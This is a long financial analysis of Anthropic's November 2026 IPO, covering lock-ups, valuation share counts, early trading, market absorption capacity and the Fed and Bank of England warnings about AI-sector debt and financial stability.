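Michael Kramer, the investor who wrote the MarketWatch article, thinks the new supply could push the price down for a year. To see how, suppose 100 investors each want one share, and the most eager values it at $100, the next at $99, and so on. If only eight shares are for sale, they go to the eight most eager buyers at about $93. If 33 are for sale, the price has to fall to about $68 to attract enough buyers, even though nobody has changed their mind about the company. A small free float can therefore let the most eager investors set the price.

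Real investors can read the release dates in the prospectus and pay less from the start, and professionals can bet against shares they find too expensive. Many insiders will also keep their shares, and the table shows only how many they are allowed to sell.

Goldman's figures suggest that most of the price drop around the end of a lock-up is temporary. Since 2017 the average newly listed share has fallen about 5% in the month before its lock-up ended and then recovered, according to Tickmill. Shares listed since 2023 fell more, by about 10% in the six months before a standard 180-day lock-up ended, but within three months of that date they had generally risen above their first-day close. However, none of those companies had close to $200 billion of shares unlocked in one day, and with staggered dates Anthropic's buyers have no single date to wait for.

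### How much new stock the market can absorb

People who think the market can absorb the new shares often point to how much cash investors hold. Deutsche Bank's analysts told clients in May that investors were able and willing to buy more shares, partly because of "huge household cash balances accumulated during the pandemic". They also noted that even the largest expected IPO would raise only a little over 0.1% of the S&P 500's value, according to Sen. BNY estimated that investors had $7.5 trillion in money market funds, which hold very safe short-term debt.

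These amounts show that a $100 billion offering is small, but they don't measure how many shares people want. When someone pays $1,000 for new Anthropic shares, Anthropic spends the money on chips, and the chip supplier's staff and shareholders end up with it. The economy could therefore have as much cash after a hundred IPOs as before. But investors may at some point decide they own enough AI stock, and then a company can sell them more only by lowering the price.

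David Solomon, Goldman's chief executive, was asked on 2 June whether the market could absorb share sales by SpaceX, Anthropic and OpenAI at about the same time. He said there was "plenty of liquidity in the system if the world continues to remain as optimistic", according to Quartz. He saw "more greed than there is fear" and thought that greed could turn into fear very quickly, though he also saw a good chance that the boom was closer to its beginning than its end. If Solomon is right that the money depends on optimism, it might be missing exactly when a company most needs to sell shares.

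Solomon's best evidence was Alphabet's share sale, announced the day before, because Alphabet's stock was trading well despite the size of the offering. He also expected AI's early winners to put much of their money back into new companies. But Alphabet was a very profitable company that investors had known for two decades, so its success was weak evidence of how they would respond to a company that had only just started to make money, or to several huge sales in a row.

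Goldman also earned fees from these deals. It was an agent on part of Alphabet's sale, had the top role in SpaceX's IPO, and, with Morgan Stanley, led the banks that sold Anthropic's shares. The banks buy shares from the company at slightly below the offer price and resell them at the full price, so on Anthropic's $93.5 billion IPO, each percentage point of difference was worth $935 million to them. Much of the reassuring research also came from Goldman. Anyone can check its figures on past IPOs against public prices, so they deserve more trust than Solomon's opinion of market sentiment.

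Jay Ritter, the IPO researcher, compares new shares with the cash that investors get back from companies. He said on the Goldman Sachs podcast in July that American companies have in recent years paid out about $600 billion a year in dividends and spent about $1 trillion a year buying back their own shares. That gives investors about $1.6 trillion a year to reinvest. The $223 billion that IPOs raised by late November is about 14% of that. Adding Alphabet's sale and the $26 billion of shares that Anthropic sold privately alongside its IPO brings the total to only about 21%.

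This is the most convincing argument that the market could handle the offerings of 2026, but it is weaker for what comes next. Ritter himself expected buybacks to fall in 2026. At $121 a share, all the Anthropic stock under lock-up is worth about $1.9 trillion, more than every listed American company combined spends on dividends and buybacks in a year.

Insiders won't sell all of that, and those who do sell will have money to invest. An engineer who sells $1 million of Anthropic shares and puts the money into an index fund takes no money out of the stock market as a whole, but someone still has to buy the Anthropic shares. The strain is therefore likely to show up first in the share prices of AI companies, and much less in those of supermarkets and banks.

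Owen Lamont, the fund manager who watches share sales for signs of a bubble, agrees that enough new supply must eventually lower prices, but says nobody knows how much is enough. In the 1990s the number of technology shares grew by 3% to 5% a year for several years, and the market absorbed them. He is not sure that "a couple trillion dollars here and there" would be too much now. He says companies will keep selling shares until prices fall, and only then will anyone know where the limit was.

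SpaceX, Anthropic and OpenAI are together worth about $4.5 trillion at their latest prices, or about 7% of the American stock market. If all their shares became tradable over three years, they would add a little over 2% a year to the market. Lamont's figures are higher, but they cover only technology shares. As a percentage of technology shares alone, the new supply would be considerably larger than 2% a year, and it might exceed what investors absorbed in the 1990s.

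Anthropic's IPO tested a small part of investors' capacity to buy new shares. Anthropic (2026) announced on 20 November that investors had bought all 980 million shares it first offered at $83, and that the banks had then used their option to sell another 147 million. Investors therefore had enough money for the largest IPO ever, at a valuation about a quarter below what people had expected in October. A harder test will come in early 2027, when holders can sell another 1.7 billion Anthropic shares after the annual results. OpenAI also expects to offer shares by the middle of that year.

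## Whether a fall in AI prices would spread through the financial system

In the week of 16 November 2026, the companies in the Nasdaq Composite index lost more than $4 trillion of market value, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). That is nearly as much as SpaceX, Anthropic and OpenAI are worth together. Prices partly recovered, and on 26 November the Bank of England reported that the recent swings in AI shares had done little damage to other markets.

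A larger fall could do more harm, mainly because of debt. A fall in share prices makes shareholders poorer, but it doesn't in itself mean that anyone has defaulted. When a borrower can't repay, the lender loses money too and may stop lending to others. AI companies and the firms that build their data centres borrowed much more in 2026 than in earlier years.

### Households, index funds and investment

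People who own shares tend to spend less after prices fall. Suppose households own half of the American stock market, which is worth about $65 trillion, and spend 3 cents less a year for each dollar they lose. A 20% fall would cost them $6.5 trillion and lower their spending by $195 billion a year, or roughly 0.6% of the American economy. That would slow growth but probably wouldn't cause a deep recession by itself.

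A fall limited to the newest AI giants would matter much less. If SpaceX, Anthropic and OpenAI all lost half their value, their owners would lose about $2.25 trillion, and founders, staff and business partners would bear much of that loss.

Savers who have never bought an AI share may still own many through index funds. If AI-related companies make up 35% of an index and fall by 40%, the index loses 14% even if every other share holds its price. The funds don't worsen the fall by selling, because a falling company's weight in the fund shrinks automatically. They have to sell only if their customers take money out.

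Lower investment could hurt the economy more than lower household spending. The US Federal Reserve found that AI investment had been an important source of American growth in 2026. It warned that disappointing profits could cause share prices to fall, credit to tighten and investment to drop at the same time, according to the Hong Kong newspaper 信報財經新聞's *聯儲局調查:87%受訪者列AI為突出金融穩定風險*. In August Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, wrote that the data-centre boom was still less than half the size of the American housing boom, which peaked at 6.6% of the economy (The Star's *Furious pace of AI investment on some Fed officials' radar now* (2026)). If data centres were 3% of the economy and companies halved their spending on them, demand would fall by 1.5% of the economy, though foreign chipmakers would bear part of that loss.

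### Investors who borrow to buy shares

Suppose a hedge fund has $10 of its own money, borrows $40 and buys $50 of shares. If the shares fall by 10%, the fund has $45 of shares and $5 of its own money left. To return to holding assets worth five times its own money, it has to sell $20 of assets. It may sell government bonds, which are easier to sell than the shares, spreading the loss to a market unrelated to AI.

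The Bank of England thinks a severe fall in shares could spread through the financial system. A smaller case has already occurred in France, where hedge funds reducing their borrowing helped push up the government's borrowing costs. According to the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), this barely affected other countries' bonds.

American hedge funds are more leveraged than at any time since the Fed's records began in 2013. A few funds account for most of the borrowing, according to the Chinese business outlet 第一财经's *美联储重磅报告* (2026). That makes forced selling one of the likelier ways for AI losses to spread, and it could happen within days.

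### How much the AI industry has borrowed

In December 2025 the Bank of England expected outside investors and lenders to fund about half of AI infrastructure spending, mostly through debt (*Financial Stability Report*, 2025). The amounts then grew quickly. The Fed first examined the subject closely in November 2026 (Lichtenberg, *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion*, 2026), but it did not measure the same thing as the Bank of England.

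| | Federal Reserve, 13 November | Bank of England, 26 November |
|---|---|---|
| New borrowing in 2026 | over $680 billion by October | over $305 billion expected for the year |
| What it covers | all debt tied to advanced computing | bonds from the largest cloud companies |
| Part of the wider market | about 31% of investment-grade debt from non-financial companies | about 8% of investment-grade bonds worldwide |
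| Debts and promises of the largest companies | about $3.8 trillion | slightly over $4 trillion |

In 2023, advanced computing made up less than 6% of the Fed's total for investment-grade debt, which rating agencies consider fairly safe. The industry borrowed $130 billion that year, and it now borrows about six times as much per month as it did then.

The $3.8 trillion is the sum of three of the Fed's figures for seven companies: about $800 billion of debt, more than $1 trillion of leases that haven't started, and more than $2 trillion of guarantees and purchase contracts. The Bank of England's total covers six companies, including SpaceX but not the chipmakers Nvidia and Broadcom.

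Neither total is an estimate of losses, because a tenant gets the use of a building in return for the rent. The Fed also added up future payments at face value, though $100 due in ten years is worth about $61 today at 5% interest.

### Who loses if the customers don't come

Many of the promises exist to help other companies borrow. Suppose a developer builds a data centre for $100, using $10 of its own money and $90 borrowed against a long lease signed by a large cloud company. If demand for AI disappoints, the cloud company still has to pay rent on an empty building, so the lenders get their money back and the cloud company's shareholders take the loss.

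The lenders face more risk if the tenant is a young AI company that stops paying. They can also lose money if the lease ends before the developer has repaid them and nobody else wants the building.

Chipmakers provide similar support. Nvidia and its competitors often promise lenders that chips will keep a certain resale value, so that smaller companies can borrow to buy them. If a chipmaker guarantees $40 for a chip that later sells for $15, it owes the lender $25. It would probably have to pay many such claims at once, in a slump when it was also selling fewer new chips.

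These arrangements could limit the damage, because rich companies would absorb losses that might otherwise bankrupt weaker ones. But they also expose the rich companies to much larger losses than their accounts suggest, as the Fed pointed out.

High-yield bond funds, life insurers and private lenders own much of the riskier debt. The largest American banks have close to $1 trillion of exposure to AI, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026). That figure includes both very safe borrowers, such as big technology firms and electricity companies, and risky developers, so it is a poor guide to how much the banks might lose. Banks also lend to the private funds that make the riskier loans, so some losses could reach them indirectly.

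### Amazon's investment in Anthropic and Anthropic's orders from Amazon

Amazon paid $5 billion for Anthropic shares in the May round, and Anthropic has promised to pay Amazon at least $110 billion for computing power. Amazon builds the data centres and buys the chips, then charges Anthropic to use them.

Amazon's $5 billion investment is the circular part, because Anthropic can use it to pay Amazon's bills and Amazon then reports sales that its own money paid for. But $5 billion covers less than 5% of the bill. Amazon has also invested in Anthropic at other times, but even $30 billion would cover only a little over a quarter.

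The rest has to come from Anthropic's customers or from other investors. So far customers have paid enough. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic's operations brought in $3.9 billion more cash than they used, which is good evidence that Amazon isn't simply paying itself through Anthropic.

Amazon's position is still riskier than an ordinary landlord's because it owns nearly 15% of its tenant, Anthropic, a stake worth well over $200 billion at the 3 December share price. If businesses lost interest in Claude, Amazon could lose its tenant and much of the value of its stake at the same time. It would then have to find new tenants while other cloud companies were probably looking for them too.

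Circular deals are more dangerous when the customer can't cover its costs from sales. OpenAI lost $1.35 for each dollar of revenue in the summer, so it needs investors' money to pay its suppliers. Amazon is also a large investor in OpenAI. If investors stopped funding it, the suppliers would lose orders even if ChatGPT use didn't fall.

### What the central banks concluded

The Bank of England called the financing of AI "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", and concluded that stress in one area was increasingly likely to spread to others. It expects AI companies to need even more money in 2027. It also thinks their borrowing may be raising interest rates around the world, which would make loans more expensive for governments and households that have nothing to do with AI.

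Even after the November fall, the Bank considered share prices high on some measures and heavily dependent on technology companies earning the profits investors expect from AI (信報財經新聞's *英國央行:AI借貸激增加劇金融體系風險*).

*Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the Bank still judged the British financial system resilient. The Bank also set out plans to lower the capital that British banks must hold, which would let them lend about £100 billion more. A regulator that expected heavy losses soon would be unlikely to loosen the rules.

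In the Fed's autumn survey, 87% of respondents named AI as an important risk to the financial system, up from 50% in the spring. The survey had only 23 respondents, so the rise was from 10 people to 20. Their worries included cyberattacks and complicated financing, which have little to do with share prices, as well as the chance that weak AI profits would pull down the whole stock market, according to Reuters' *Fed’s Barr warns on AI risks to financial system* (2026). The increase shows concern about AI, but it doesn't mean that 87% expected a crash.

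Michael Barr, a Fed governor, warned in November that opaque financing can make sell-offs worse, because it is "hard to know where risk resides". If lenders know that one of ten developers is in trouble but can't tell which, they may refuse to lend to any of them.

The European Central Bank and the Fed's interest-rate committee also warned about the danger of an AI bubble that month (Central Banking's *ECB and FOMC highlight financial stability risks from AI bubble* (2026)). The Fed's chair, Kevin Warsh, said its staff had started to model how different AI outcomes, including a disappointment, would affect the economy. That work could eventually produce an estimate of losses, which would be far more useful than the totals of debts and promises.

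### Why the damage might stay small

John Williams, head of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, told Reuters in August that he didn't see "a bubble kind of situation". He said companies with high earnings were managing the extra borrowing and that he was "not as worried" about it "right now". Cloud companies such as Microsoft and Alphabet could lose heavily on AI and still repay their lenders from their other businesses.

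A fall in share prices hurts banks less than bad loans do. A bank with $100 of loans may have only $10 of its shareholders' money behind them, so losing 5% of the loans wipes out half of that money. If savers own $100 of shares without borrowing and the shares fall by 50%, the savers lose $50 but no bank has to fail.

Households and banks also look stronger than they did before the 2008 crisis. American household debt is lower than usual relative to the economy, and banks' capital is close to a record high, according to 第一财经. The Fed described the banking system as sound.

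Anthropic's listing also supports this case. The company raised about $120 billion from shareholders in November, including its private sale to business partners. If it wastes that money, no lender loses it. The money also makes Anthropic's suppliers safer, because Anthropic can keep paying them for longer if sales slow.

But shareholders' money doesn't always replace debt. SpaceX sold bonds within about a month of its listing, and in November it agreed a $32 billion debt deal to obtain chips. Lenders are more willing to lend to a company that has plenty of shareholders' money, so a listing can lead to more borrowing. Anthropic's suppliers can also borrow against its promises to pay roughly $900 billion for computing and infrastructure.

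The growth of borrowing in 2026 weakens Williams's argument but doesn't refute it. The Fed found that strong cash flow had reduced the cloud companies' need to borrow, at least until this year, and these companies can probably carry much more debt. The bigger concern is smaller companies that have no other profitable business, such as a search engine or online shop, to cover their interest payments. The Fed compared the boom with the building of telecoms networks in the 1990s, and thought investment might soon be growing faster than it did then.

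Central banks may also have less room to cut interest rates, as they usually do after a crash, because the conflict in the Middle East has raised energy prices and inflation. Some Fed officials suggested raising rates by half a point in December. A severe crash would probably change their minds, since it would also lower inflation, but they might act later than they otherwise would.

### Signs of stress in late November and early December

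Bond prices are among the quickest indicators. A bond's spread is the extra interest lenders want over a safe government bond, and it rises when they worry more about losing their money.

| Indicator | Latest state | Date in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Spreads on investment-grade bonds | little changed and lower than usual | 28 October |
| Spreads on riskier company bonds | slightly higher | 28 October |
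| Spreads for lower-rated AI borrowers | higher | 26 November |
| CoreWeave's notes due in 2031 | about 74 cents on the dollar, yielding about 18% | late November |
| Large new loans | SpaceX agreed a $32 billion debt deal | mid to late November |
| Private lenders | some more selective about AI and data-centre deals | late November |
| OpenAI's private share sale | target cut to $20 billion at most | about 1 December |

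The Fed's bond figures predate the worst of the November fall in shares. Spreads for weaker AI borrowers rose, according to the Bank of England's later report, as described in EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026).

CoreWeave, which runs data centres and rents out computing power, shows the clearest strain. If government bonds yield about 5% and lenders would recover 40 cents on the dollar after a default, a yield of 18% implies roughly a one-in-five chance of default each year. Investors also want a higher return for taking that risk, so they probably think default is less likely than that. But a company that had to borrow at 18% would find it very hard to refinance its loans as they came due.

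Lenders, however, were still willing to provide SpaceX, a large AI borrower, with tens of billions of dollars during a bad month for shares, so the trouble was mostly among weaker companies. It would be much more serious if Oracle or Meta suddenly had to pay far more to borrow, because so many other loans depend on their promises.

Some banks were trying to reduce their exposure. Faisal cites reports that Citi and JPMorgan were offering portfolios of AI loans to other investors, and that the Spanish bank BBVA was considering passing on the risk of about €500 million of data-centre loans. Banks often do this when they have lent a lot to one industry, so these reports are only mild evidence that the banks were afraid. Such deals make banks safer but move the risk to investors that regulators can see less clearly.

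Private lenders also face withdrawals. The Fed found that investors were taking out more than they put in, and that some funds were limiting withdrawals. This began before the November fall and isn't only about AI, but withdrawals leave a fund with less to lend when a data-centre developer needs a new loan.

Cancelled data centres would probably be a later sign, because a company that has half-finished a building usually has good reason to complete it and tends to cut future projects first. About half of the fund managers in Bank of America's November survey already expected such a cut within six months. A cut would hurt chipmakers and builders first. Lenders would lose money only if developers then failed to find tenants or couldn't refinance their loans.

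## How investors priced Anthropic in November 2026

In October 2026 people expected Anthropic to list at a valuation of up to $2 trillion. On 18 November it set an offer price of $83 a share, which valued it at $1.5 trillion. Over the next 11 trading days, investors paid from $73.85 to more than $124 a share, although Anthropic published no new accounts in that time.

Anthropic listed while the rest of the market was falling. The day after its first trade, the S&P 500 closed more than 10% below its October record, so Anthropic's early share price partly reflected a bad week across AI companies.

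### From talk of $2 trillion to an offer price of $83

By early November the valuation under discussion had come down to $1.5 trillion, and some investors thought even that was high. They were pressing for a lower price before committing, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic targets US$1 trillion IPO valuation* (2026). On 10 November Anthropic filed a price range of $70 to $78 a share.

The range valued Anthropic at between $1.27 trillion and $1.41 trillion on the share count behind the $1.5 trillion figure, or 6% to 15% less than investors had been discussing. The cut looked like a third because the headline figure of about $1 trillion counted fewer shares.

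Eight days later Anthropic priced its shares at $83, above the range. At $78 it would have raised up to $64.4 billion, which implies about 826 million shares. It sold 980 million, about a fifth more, and raised $81.3 billion. The banks then took another 147 million shares, which lifted the total to $93.5 billion.

The Associated Press' *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026) treats the price as a sign of broad enthusiasm for AI stocks, despite the loss of Nvidia's chief executive and worries about a bubble. It is good evidence that investors ordered more shares than Anthropic had first planned to sell. But a company and its banks choose the price range, and a cautious range makes it easier to announce a higher price later. The final price only brought Anthropic back to the $1.5 trillion valuation that some investors had resisted the week before.

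### Suppliers and small investors among the buyers

Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, Advanced Micro Devices (AMD), Broadcom, Micron and TSMC agreed in advance to buy $26 billion of shares in a separate private sale. Buyers like these, known as cornerstone investors, reassure others that a large offering will raise enough money.

All seven supply chips or computing power, so their purchases, like the suppliers' purchases in May, are weak evidence that the price was reasonable. But they paid only about 22% of the $119.5 billion raised in the two sales.

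Anthropic also set aside up to 20% of the IPO shares for small investors, according to *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (Revell, 2026). That is up to 196 million of the original 980 million shares, worth about $16 billion at the offer price.

Small investors often have to wait until trading starts, which made a large difference here. An investor who put $1,000 into the offering got about 12 shares, while one who invested $1,000 at the first trade got about nine. At the lowest price in late November, their shares were worth $890 and $662. On 3 December, they were worth roughly $1,458 and $1,086.

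### Why Anthropic was worth both $1 trillion and $1.5 trillion

A company's basic value is its share price times the number of shares that exist now. Its fully diluted value also counts shares it has promised or reserved, such as staff awards and shares for lenders who can swap their loans for stock. Dividing a published valuation by the share price shows which share count it uses.

The table includes two valuations of Anthropic. Euronews' *Anthropic shares open 34% above IPO price in Nasdaq debut* (2026) gives $2 trillion at the first trade, and MarketWatch's *Anthropic is getting fast-tracked into the Nasdaq-100* (2026) gives $1.58 trillion.

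| Published valuation | Share price | Implied number of shares |
|---|---|---|
| $1.02 trillion, top of the filed range | $78 | 13.1 billion |
| $1.58 trillion, 3 December | $121.04 | 13.1 billion |
| $1.5 trillion, offer price | $83 | 18.1 billion |
| $2 trillion, first trade | $111.50 | 17.9 billion |

Anthropic therefore has about 13 billion basic shares, or 18 billion fully diluted. At $83 a share, the company is worth roughly $1.1 trillion on the basic count and $1.5 trillion on the diluted one. Some commentators in mid-November gave exactly those two figures as the range for Anthropic's likely valuation, so the apparent uncertainty about the price may have come partly from counting shares differently.

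The prospectus figures roughly confirm both share counts. They give about 13.4 billion issued shares, about 300 million more than the published valuations imply. The lower count probably leaves out either the private sale of about 313 million shares at $83 or the roughly 300 million shares added by the enlargement of the IPO and the banks' extra shares.

In the higher count, the lock-ups cover about 15.5 billion shares, including staff awards and convertible notes, and the IPO adds 1.1 billion, for a subtotal of 16.6 billion. The remaining 1.5 billion or so are probably shares Anthropic has reserved for future awards.

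On 20 November, Lichtenberg (2026) gave a third figure in *BNP Paribas sees 'panic selling'*, writing that the IPO had valued Anthropic at $1.414 trillion. This fits 18.1 billion shares at $78 a share, so it was most likely a fully diluted value from before the final pricing.

The fully diluted value is usually the safer one for a buyer. Suppose a company is worth $1,800 and has 13 shares, with another five promised to its staff. Dividing $1,800 by 13 gives about $138 a share, but once the staff get their shares, each of the 18 is worth only $100. Counting every promised share can undervalue each share, because some staff leave before they earn their awards and others have to pay for their shares.

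Anthropic's rank among American companies also depends on which shares are counted. MarketWatch placed it just below Meta, which was worth $1.63 trillion on 3 December. On a fully diluted basis, Anthropic was worth about $2.19 trillion that day. Meta has also promised shares to its staff, but probably far fewer relative to its size, so Anthropic had already overtaken it by this measure.

### How much the price rose after May

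The $965 billion valuation from May was almost certainly fully diluted too. Forge lists the main May price as $589.01 a share, which implies about 1.64 billion shares. If Anthropic later split each share into ten, that becomes 16.4 billion, and the new shares it sold in November bring the total to about 17.8 billion, very close to the 18.1 billion behind the IPO valuation. If the May figure had counted only issued shares, the split would have had to be about seven for one, which would be odd.

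When shares are counted the same way both times, Anthropic's valuation rose 55%, from $965 billion in May to $1.5 trillion. Comparing the May figure with the basic value at the offer price gives a misleading rise of about 12%.

Part of that 55% is the cash that Anthropic raised. The company received about $117 billion from the two November sales, not counting the proceeds from shares that existing holders sold. Without that money, the $1.5 trillion becomes about $1.38 trillion, 43% more than in May. The share price rose by a similar amount. Adjusted for a ten-for-one split, the May investors paid $58.90 a share, and the offer price was 41% higher. By 3 December their shares had more than doubled in value, although most of those investors couldn't sell yet.

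### The first 11 days of trading

The value columns in the table use 13.05 billion and 18.07 billion shares.

| Date in 2026 | Share price | Compared with the offer price | Basic value | Fully diluted value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 November, offer price | $83 | – | $1.08 trillion | $1.50 trillion |
| 19 November, first trade | $111.50 | +34% | $1.46 trillion | $2.01 trillion |
| 19 November, close | about $97 | +17% | $1.27 trillion | $1.75 trillion |
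| 20 November, close | about $88 | +6% | $1.15 trillion | $1.59 trillion |
| Week of 23 November, low | $73.85 | −11% | $0.96 trillion | $1.33 trillion |
| 27 November, close | $91.88 | +11% | $1.20 trillion | $1.66 trillion |
| 30 November, close | $106.45 | +28% | $1.39 trillion | $1.92 trillion |
| 3 December, close | $121.04 | +46% | $1.58 trillion | $2.19 trillion |
| 4 December, close | about $126 | +52% | $1.64 trillion | $2.28 trillion |

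The first-day close comes from Stan's *Anthropic shares close 17% above their IPO price* (2026). The low and the 30 November close come from AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026), a machine-written summary that cites CNBC.

The last figure is the least certain because it rests on a 4.1% gain for 4 December reported in 商业侦探社's *AI股集体下跌，为啥Anthropic还能逆势涨？* (2026), which its publisher labels as AI-generated. The shares were volatile that day, reaching $124.17 soon after the market opened and falling to $114.44 by 9:47, according to 每日经济新闻's *Anthropic股价盘中创上市新高后迅速转跌 跌幅扩大至5.5%* (2026).

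Anthropic closed at $91.88 on Friday 27 November. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Rise 15.86% as U.S. Stocks Finish Higher* (2026) describes the gain on the following Monday, and adding 15.86% to $91.88 gives $106.45, the close on 30 November. EconoTimes' *Anthropic's ANT Falls More Than 2% in Dec. 7 Overnight Trading* (2026) wrongly gives $91.88 as the close for Friday 4 December, which would mean Anthropic had lost almost a quarter of its value in a day.

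By early December, the market valued Anthropic at the $2 trillion people had hoped for in October, but the company had already sold its IPO shares at $83. At the 3 December price, those 1.127 billion shares would have brought in about $43 billion more, though nobody could have known that on 18 November, and a sale that large might have pushed the price down.

### An ordinary first day and a quick fall

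The 17% first-day gain was close to the long-run average of about 19% in Jay Ritter's records, though above the usual gain for large companies. It was far below the 1999 average, so it is weak evidence of a mania.

The shares opened at $111.50 and closed at about $97, after climbing to about $115 according to *Anthropic-Aktie mit 56 % Rally in 6 Tagen* (2026). Investors in the offering gained 17%, a total of about $16 billion, but anyone who bought at the first trade had lost 13% by the close.

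On 24 November, the fourth trading day, Anthropic's shares fell below their IPO price of $83. Facebook's shares fell below their IPO price on their second day in 2012, and SpaceX's did so after about a month. Reuters sensibly concluded in *Anthropic falls below US$83 IPO price in swift reversal after record listing* (2026) that an early fall is a poor guide to a share's long-run performance.

Peter Andersen, who runs an investment firm, told Reuters that Anthropic, like most IPOs, probably "came in overpriced" and that the market was now finding its true value. But most IPOs close above their offer price on the first day, and within seven trading days of his remark, Anthropic's shares were 46% above their offer price.

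The banks' extra shares also mattered. Banks usually sell investors about 15% more shares than the company has issued, and must then get hold of the missing ones:

1. If the price falls below the offer price, they buy the missing shares on the market. This is cheaper for them, and their buying supports the price.
2. If the price rises, they use an option to buy the missing shares from the company at the offer price, less their fee.

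On 20 November Anthropic announced that the banks had used the option, which was cheaper than buying shares on the market because the price was still above $83. Two trading days later the shares fell below $83, and the banks no longer had to buy any. Their use of the option raised $12.2 billion for Anthropic but removed up to the same amount of purchases that could have supported the share price.

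The banks' purchases might have slowed the fall for a day or two, but probably not longer. Investors traded about $21.6 billion of Anthropic shares on 4 December alone, according to 商业侦探社.

### The Amodeis' share sales

Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, each sold more than 3.37 million shares on 20 November for over $280 million. Reuters reported the sales on the day the shares fell below the offer price, and listed further insider selling among the risks to the share price. It gave no reason for the sales.

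The terms suggest that the Amodeis weren't reacting to the market, although the timing looks bad. They sold to the banks that ran the IPO, and the amounts work out to about $83 a share, while the shares closed at about $88 that day. People trying to profit from the first-day rise would have wanted the market price. The shares they sold were most likely among the extra shares the banks took, on terms agreed before trading began.

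Together the two sales raised about $560 million, or 0.6% of the IPO. Their small size is only weak evidence that the Amodeis expected the shares to do well, because they had little freedom to sell more. The early exemption from the lock-up covered staff and non-founder directors, so selling to the banks was probably the founders' only chance to sell that month. If they thought $83 was too high, the share price didn't bear that out for at least the next two weeks. At the 3 December price, the shares each of them sold would have been worth about $408 million.

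### What caused the November correction

The S&P 500 set its record on 6 October. On 20 November it fell for the seventh time in a row, losing 3.6% (3.7% in the title of the Associated Press' *S&P 500 sinks 3.7% and the Nasdaq composite goes negative* (2026)). The Nasdaq lost everything it had gained in 2026. Taiwan's stock market, which depends heavily on chipmakers, had its worst week since 1997.

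Technology analyst Bob O'Donnell had just called Anthropic's launch "a critical step in reassuring the market about the potential for AI", but any reassurance lasted less than a day.

The Associated Press's *A 10% drop for the stock market is unnerving* (2026) names several causes: high share prices, the cost of data centres and the borrowing to pay for them, an expected rise in interest rates, hostile politics, and the crisis at Nvidia. These causes are hard to separate because they all affected the same companies, but the dates and prices help to distinguish them.

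Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on 12 November after some of the company's most advanced chips had ended up in China. The market's worst week followed. When Nvidia brought Huang back on 23 November, AI shares led a broad rally. Because prices fell after he left and rose when he returned, the turmoil at Nvidia probably explains a good part of the mid-November fall, but it can't explain the declines before 12 November.

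On 5 November, two days after the midterm elections, the Nasdaq had its largest one-day fall in 19 months. Democrats had won both chambers of Congress, and Texas and Georgia had elected governors who promised to stop new data centres. This is good evidence that the elections mattered to investors, though the Nasdaq had already fallen more than 5% in October. On 20 November, President Trump threatened a "tremendous tax" on American companies that build data centres abroad, which would make it harder for them to avoid the restrictions at home.

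Higher interest rates reduce the value of profits that are years away, but a quarter-point rise doesn't reduce it by much. If investors want 10% a year, $100 of profit in ten years is worth $38.55 today. If they want 10.25%, it is worth $37.69, or 2% less. A full point would lower it by only 9%. AI shares also rallied in late November while investors still expected the Federal Reserve to raise rates in December. Rates may have further weakened an already weak market, but they don't explain a fall this large by themselves.

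SpaceX had to offer lenders 8.3% a year to complete its $32 billion debt sale. Each extra percentage point on that debt costs $320 million a year. Luke Lango, an investment newsletter writer, thought funding was running out for weaker AI borrowers such as CoreWeave. Concern about debt probably explains why the bad news did so much damage, since a company that needs new loans every few months suffers more when confidence drops. It doesn't explain why prices fell in one particular week, because it had been growing all year.

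Anthropic's IPO may also have contributed to the fall, because some investors had to sell other shares to pay for it. But the IPO raised $93.5 billion, while the companies in the Nasdaq lost more than $4 trillion in market value that week. Even if each dollar of selling had lowered share values by five dollars, the IPO would account for only about an eighth of the loss.

Opinions differed on whether the fall would continue. A strategist at BNP Paribas described "panic selling", while analysts at Deutsche Bank and JPMorgan expected it to pass. Chris Larkin of the broker E*Trade pointed out that only five of the last 15 corrections had become bear markets (falls of at least 20%).

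Lango wrote around midday on 20 November that money was "leaving tech, not the market". By the close of trading, the Dow, which has fewer technology companies, was also in a correction.

### Why Anthropic rose while other AI shares fell

By 4 December the S&P 500 was 5.5% above its close on 20 November, but at least 5% below its record. It fell 1.5% that day, and the Nasdaq fell 2.4%, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026).

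Investors' main new worry was OpenAI, whose annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier and almost 20% below its target for the quarter. Customers had shown little excitement about its latest model, GPT-6.2. Investors were also concerned about Nvidia, which was likely to miss the deadline for filing its quarterly report.

The Brussels Times' *Wall Street ends in the red as tech stocks stumble* (2026) reports that Nvidia and Broadcom each lost 7.8% and AMD lost 8%. In Japan, shares of SoftBank, an early OpenAI investor, went from a 15% gain to a 7% loss in one day. Lango's description fits this drop much better than the November one, because more companies in the S&P 500 rose than fell, according to the Associated Press' *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain* (2026). Interest rates can't have been the cause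 this time, since a weak jobs report had made investors expect fewer rate increases in 2027.

Anthropic apparently rose to a record on the same day. Reuters had written in November that investors widely treated it as a proxy for the AI industry, but its shares have been a poor one so far:

| Date in 2026 | Other AI shares | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| 20 November | Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom and Micron fell about 12% to 14% | fell about 9% |
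| 23 November | rose after Huang's return | fell slightly |
| 4 December | Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom fell about 8% | rose about 4% |

Lichtenberg wrote that Anthropic "led the AI slide" on 20 November, but by his own figures the large chipmakers fell further.

The news that Anthropic will join the Nasdaq-100 can't explain most of the December rise in its shares, although funds that track the index will soon have to buy them. Nasdaq announced the entry on the evening of 3 December, after the shares had already risen almost 50% from their lowest close. Some traders had probably worked out earlier that Anthropic would qualify. Joining an index also doesn't guarantee a gain. SpaceX's shares fell nearly 7% on the day it joined, according to AAP's *Anthropic nabs Nasdaq 100 spot after wild post-IPO ride* (2026).

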